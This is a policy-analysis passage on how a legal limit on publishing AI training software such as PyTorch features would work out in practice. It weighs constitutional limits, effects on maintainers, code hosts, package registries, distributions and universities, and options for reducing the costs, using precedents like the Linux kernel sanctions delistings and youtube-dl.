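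European law falls between the two. The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression, including scientific work, but lets governments restrict it for reasons such as national security if the restriction is lawful and proportionate. A government could defend a narrow licensing requirement for training code more easily under the Convention than under US law. In Britain, judges can declare that an Act of Parliament breaches the Convention but can't strike it down.

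A treaty would not remove the constitutional obstacle in the United States. The main opinion in *Reid v. Covert*, a 1957 Supreme Court case, states that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. The United States could therefore sign an agreement like MIRI's and then lose the power to enforce its publication rules at home, while China kept enforcing them.

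## What a restriction would change for open-source projects and software distribution

Even if a publication limit survived in court, it would still have to work through the people and services that distribute open-source software. Suppose Congress required a licence to publish new software specially designed to train one model across more than 1,000 chips, and an engineer then wrote such a feature for PyTorch.

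The wide use of PyTorch shows how many people a rule of this kind could affect. In 2025 it had tens of millions of downloads a month from PyPI, the main package registry for Python, and hundreds of thousands of public projects on GitHub listed it as a dependency. The download figure is a rough guide to the number of users, because it includes downloads by automated tests and leaves out copies from PyTorch's own server.

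### Maintainers and foreign contributors

The engineer would normally publish the feature before anyone at PyTorch had read it. Outsiders propose changes by posting code publicly on GitHub, where the maintainers discuss it and decide whether to include it in the official version. A maintainer who saw that the feature needed a licence could reject it, but other people might already have copies.

To comply reliably, an open-source project would need a confidential channel for anything the rule might cover, and someone able to judge borderline cases. Many projects already have such a channel for security flaws, which developers fix in private for a few days or weeks before announcing the fix. Unlike those fixes, a feature that failed to get a licence would never become public.

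Showing a restricted feature to a contributor abroad would count as an export, so any channel for developing it would need export licences or would have to exclude foreigners. PyTorch has many foreign contributors. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, counted the lines of code that selected American, Chinese and European companies and universities added to or removed from AI projects each day. They found Chinese contributions in PyTorch, in NumPy and in vLLM, a program for running trained language models. The count shows that people in all three regions build these tools together, but it is a poor measure of each contribution's importance, since a ten-line fix can matter more than a thousand lines of tests.

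Gupta and Reddie were responding to a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The bill would have banned importing AI technology from China, exporting it to China, and conducting joint AI research with Chinese companies and universities. Its definition of AI included any automated process that uses computation to determine outcomes, which describes nearly all software.

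Under the import ban, an American company that updated NumPy might have unknowingly broken the law, because few organisations can say who wrote each part of their code. In 2021, American officials began requiring software bills of materials, which list a program's components, but Gupta and Reddie report that government and industry still struggle to trace where code comes from. The export ban would have applied to an American researcher who posted code publicly if a Chinese university then downloaded it.

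The Hawley bill is a clear example of an AI proposal that would have covered ordinary software, but it was that broad because it aimed to separate two economies. A government that wanted only to slow the spread of training methods would have no reason to ban imports of general numerical libraries such as NumPy.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has lost contributors because of the law. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, removed about a dozen developers with Russian connections from its list of official maintainers, citing compliance requirements. They could return if they supplied "sufficient documentation" (Saran, 2024, *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked*). American sanctions on Russia's technology sector had taken effect the month before.

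The Linux kernel project published its lawyers' advice only after an outcry. It's FOSS reported that, under this advice, nobody could be listed as a maintainer if their employer was on the US Treasury's sanctions list or belonged to a company on it. Serge Semin, one of the removed maintainers, complained in a farewell message to the kernel's mailing list that a senior maintainer would not tell him which requirements applied. Another maintainer apologised for how the project had handled the matter. The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia* reports that a year earlier the project had refused code from an employee of Baikal Electronics, a sanctioned Russian company.

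A limit on training software would apply to code, not to people and their employers as sanctions do, so it would not require PyTorch to remove anyone. The kernel's reaction to sanctions is still a useful guide to how a project behaves under legal pressure. The project removed developers before explaining why, and left them to prove that the sanctions did not apply to them. PyTorch's foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that also supports the kernel, so it might well receive similarly cautious advice.

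### Code hosts

A project that needed to limit a new feature to Americans would have to leave GitHub's public site, which has no setting to restrict by country who can see a repository (the online folder that holds a project's code and history). GitHub advises customers with export-controlled code to run a separate edition of its software on their own machines, and its terms make users responsible for obeying export law.

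In July 2019, GitHub restricted accounts to comply with American sanctions. Users in Iran, Syria, Crimea, Cuba and North Korea lost private repositories and paid services but kept access to public projects, according to GeekWire. Nat Friedman, then the chief executive, said GitHub had done "no more than what is required by the law". Tech Monitor described developers who suddenly lost access to months of work, and quoted one who said GitHub had also blocked web pages for public projects. Users had little or no warning, according to Investigating and Archiving the Scholarly Git Experience's *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*.

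GitHub still identifies users in sanctioned places partly from internet addresses and payment records, and lets people appeal mistakes. Some restricted users cannot download or delete their private code. A user with a free individual account can regain access to a locked private repository by making it public. Sanctions law allows this because it treats public code more leniently than private code. A limit on publishing training software would treat public code more strictly than private code, so a user who made a repository of training software public to regain access could be committing an offence.

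GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced that it had obtained a US government licence to offer all its services in Iran. Getting the licence took two years of talks, according to Telangana Today's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US* (2021). GitHub later reopened its private and paid services in Syria, after the United States eased its rules. Both changes helped developers, but GitHub belongs to Microsoft and could pay lawyers throughout the Iran talks.

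In October 2020, GitHub removed the video downloader youtube-dl after a claim about the software itself. The Recording Industry Association of America argued that the program broke YouTube's copy protection and that its documentation encouraged people to copy particular songs, according to Engadget's *GitHub revamps copyright takedown policy after restoring YouTube-dl*. While it was offline, users posted copies without the references to YouTube. EFF then wrote to GitHub that the program fetched videos the same way a web browser does, and GitHub restored it, according to iTnews' *Github restores YouTube-DL, tweaks copyright takedown process*.

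GitHub had removed a lawful program because of a complaint, without any court involvement. According to WITNESS's *Archivists’ Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim*, the company told Human Rights Watch that the copyright provision was "outdated and too broad" when applied to source code, but that GitHub had to comply anyway. GitHub promised to examine such complaints more closely and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers. Pixel Envy's *GitHub Reinstates youtube-dl After RIAA Demanded Its Removal* quotes GitHub's policy of first giving owners a chance to fix a project if a change would be enough.

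Complaints about training software would be harder to judge than complaints about youtube-dl, which anyone can run to see what it does. A reviewer would need to know the research literature to decide whether an optimizer was new. A host that faced penalties for leaving up a restricted file, but none for removing a lawful one, would probably remove most of the files that officials or competitors complained about.

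### Registries, mirrors and Linux distributions

The Python Software Foundation, an American non-profit, runs PyPI, which hosts hundreds of thousands of projects and publishes new releases within minutes, without human review. To enforce the licence, the foundation could hold back new versions of selected projects until someone had reviewed them. Reviewing every upload would require many more staff, and a developer could avoid the selective check by choosing a new project name.

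Removing a version that is already in use causes more damage. In 2016 the author of left-pad, an 11-line program that adds spaces to text, withdrew it from npm, the JavaScript package registry. Thousands of projects that relied on it, often through other packages, stopped installing properly until npm restored it a couple of hours later. PyPI has a less disruptive method called yanking, which makes installers skip a release unless a program asks for exactly that version. Yanking would protect existing users but leave the restricted file on the server.

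Tsinghua University in Beijing runs a regularly updated copy of PyPI, called a mirror, for users in China. American officials could order PyPI to delete a file, but the university could keep its copy, so even a release that stayed up for only an hour might remain available abroad.

Linux distributions, the operating systems that volunteers and companies assemble from thousands of programs, would have to decide which version of PyTorch to carry. Under the old encryption rules, Debian, one of the largest distributions, kept encryption programs in a separate archive on servers outside the United States until 2002, so that nobody would export them from an American server. A distribution could do the same with restricted training software, and users anywhere could then install it from servers abroad.

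California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025 and effective 1 January 2027, puts a different kind of legal pressure on distributions. It requires operating systems to ask for the user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, to app stores and developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), the original act applied to anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system on a general-purpose computer. That included volunteers, who faced penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child for an intentional violation.

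Open-source projects responded very differently to age-verification laws. MidnightBSD, a small free operating system, added a licence clause that bars Californians from using it on desktop computers, according to Linux Magazine's *Some Linux Distros Skirt Age Verification Laws*. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, consulted its lawyers and said it had no concrete plans, according to Slashdot's *EFF, Ubuntu and Other Distros Discuss How to Respond to Age-Verification Laws*. The developers of systemd, which manages the start-up of most Linux systems, added an optional field for a birth date, as OSnews' *The reports of age verification in Linux are greatly exaggerated for now* explains. The developer of Omarchy Linux refused to do anything, according to It's FOSS's *How Linux and BSD Distros Are Responding to the New Age Verification*.

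The most cautious response to California's age verification law came from DB48X, a free replacement for the software inside certain pocket calculators. Biometric Update's *California's OS-based age verification law challenges open-source community* reported that DB48X's developers decided it was "probably an operating system under these laws" and announced that Californians could not use it once the law took effect. The article also quotes Fedora's project leader, who thought a single extra file on the computer might be enough to comply. Some projects' refusals were protests as much as legal caution, but Californians would have lost the calculator software either way.

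California then exempted most of them. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed a law that excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it (text in CalMatters, 2026). The law also excludes components not offered to consumers as separate apps. Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law* takes this to cover libraries from package managers, and notes that SteamOS's status is unclear because Valve, the games company, combines open components with its own closed program. EFF had raised a similar doubt in May about open-source systems inside commercial products. Before the exemption, volunteers spent most of a year unsure whether they would be breaking the law.

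A limit on publishing AI training software could not use California's main exemption, which covers software under open licences. PyTorch and much of Megatron-LM have licences that let anyone copy and change them, so the same exemption would free almost all the software the limit was meant to cover.

### Cloud providers and university courses

Cloud companies rent out machines with PyTorch already installed. If the installed version included the restricted feature, they would have to check which customers could lawfully receive it. They could do this more easily than a registry, because they know who pays for each account and how many chips it uses, but the checks would still take time. An analyst quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) expects even China's lighter rules to delay or prevent some partnerships between Chinese AI companies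 and global cloud providers.

Most university courses could keep using an older version of PyTorch, since their assignments need far fewer than 1,000 chips. The rule would affect research groups with time on national supercomputers much more. A group that wanted to test the feature would need permission to show it to its foreign students, and perhaps separate permission for partners abroad. Gupta and Reddie report that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, so this would be a common problem.

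### How large the costs would be

In 2024, the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou produced the best-known estimate of the value of open-source software. They calculated that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own versions of the programs it uses, the total would be about $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. An earlier study for the European Commission estimated that open source added between €65 billion and €95 billion to the EU's economy in 2018.

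These figures don't apply directly to training software, because they cover all kinds of programs and coding agents have since made rewriting a program cheaper. But the gap between $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion helps explain what a publication limit does. When a library disappears, someone can write a replacement once and publish it for everyone, but if the law forbids publishing it, each company that needs a replacement has to pay for its own. A limit on a few large-scale features would cause a tiny fraction of this loss, because few organisations train on 1,000 chips. A limit on the whole of PyTorch would affect every company and laboratory that uses machine learning.

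Hoffmann and his colleagues also found that 5% of developers created more than 95% of the value to users. Losing three experts might therefore set a project back for years, even if losing a hundred occasional contributors would hardly affect it. Nobody can tell in advance which developers a rule would drive away.

Developers who can't work on a common version may build a separate one. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, leads development of MindSpore, an alternative to PyTorch, and has tuned it for its own Ascend processors. Gupta and Reddie credit this tuning with helping Huawei's 910C reach about 60% of the performance of an H100, and argue that the same effort spent on PyTorch could have helped users of every kind of chip. Huawei would probably have built MindSpore anyway, since American chip controls gave it enough reason to avoid American software. But limits on publishing new PyTorch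 features would give foreign developers another reason to switch to MindSpore.

Supporters of a halt may not see all of this as a loss, because teams that solve the same problem separately make slower progress than teams that share their work, and MIRI wants slower progress. But a version developed abroad would be beyond the reach of American officials, and it might attract the people those officials most wanted to watch.

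A publication limit would affect large companies least. They can keep using new training software without publishing it, and they already employ lawyers who deal with export rules. A small laboratory would need much the same legal advice for one release as Google would. Smith and colleagues write that control of PyTorch lets its owners shape the default designs and methods of the whole field, and that restricting access to models concentrates power further. They also warn that large firms use open releases to strengthen their own position, so an unrestricted system favours them too.

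How much the limit would add to that advantage depends on the threshold. Tan and colleagues argue that large-scale AI has already broken the old assumption that a competent volunteer with an ordinary computer can take part in development. A limit that began at 1,000 chips would take little from people who could not use that many anyway, though they would lose the chance to learn from the code. A limit that began at eight chips would affect students, small companies and most university groups.

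Outside safety research could also suffer. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained a set of models called Pythia and published saved copies from many points in their training, so that researchers could study how a model's abilities and faults develop. It trained them with its own library, built partly from Megatron-LM. Tan and colleagues point out that outsiders who study a closed model through its developer's service may face monitoring, can lose their access, and often cannot confirm which version they are testing.

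But most safety tests need only a finished model. Pythia's largest model had 12 billion weights, so a team could repeat that work with software that is already public. The greater loss would be the ability to study new training methods. If a method made models more likely to deceive people, outside researchers could not test it and would depend on the companies using it to notice and report the problem.

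### Ways to reduce the costs

Supporters of publication limits have several ways to protect ordinary developers, and each one leaves some software uncontrolled.

| Measure | What it would save | What it would leave uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Leave existing versions alone | Current programs, courses and research that can be repeated | Everything published before the rule |
| Restrict only new large-scale features | Nearly all of PyTorch, and projects that use a few chips | New optimizers, small trainers and perhaps software that links many small sites |
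| Offer licensed access | University research and safety testing | Leaks from approved users |
| Protect volunteers from liability | Hobby projects, registries and distributions that would otherwise withdraw | Files that spread before anyone gives notice |

If a restriction exempted versions already published, registries would not have to delete files that other programs need, which would prevent a repeat of the left-pad incident. Projects could keep fixing the old versions for people without licences, but officials would still have to decide which fixes counted as new methods.

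If a restriction covered only large-scale features, PyTorch's developers could move those features into a separate add-on. Everyone could keep downloading the main library, and only the add-on would need a licence. Megatron-LM already works in roughly this way, as a separate program that uses PyTorch. But the main library would need a connection point for the add-on, which could revive the 1990s dispute over encryption hooks. Supporters of a restriction who want to keep its burden low would have to leave the connection point unrestricted and accept that some people would build substitutes for the add-on.

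Licensed access would let approved people use software that nobody could post publicly. A university might sign one agreement for all its researchers, so students would not have to apply separately. GitHub's licence for Iran covered the whole country but took two years to get. Volunteer projects would benefit only if officials answered within weeks and charged nothing. Licensed users could not pass the code on freely, so other people could not check or build on their results as easily as they do now.

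Liability protection would do the most to stop people withdrawing out of fear. Under California's law on age signals, only the attorney general can sue, and companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for wrong signals. A law on training software could protect hosts, registries and unpaid contributors until an official told them a particular file was restricted. It could also require officials to say within a fixed time whether a planned release needed a licence. Projects like DB48X would then have less reason to shut users out.

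The rule would leave a gap before the notice is given. An official might need days to find a new feature and longer to understand it, and by then mirrors and users would have copies. A legislature could narrow the gap by protecting only people who had no reason to suspect a problem, but cautious volunteers would then again be unsure whether they were protected.
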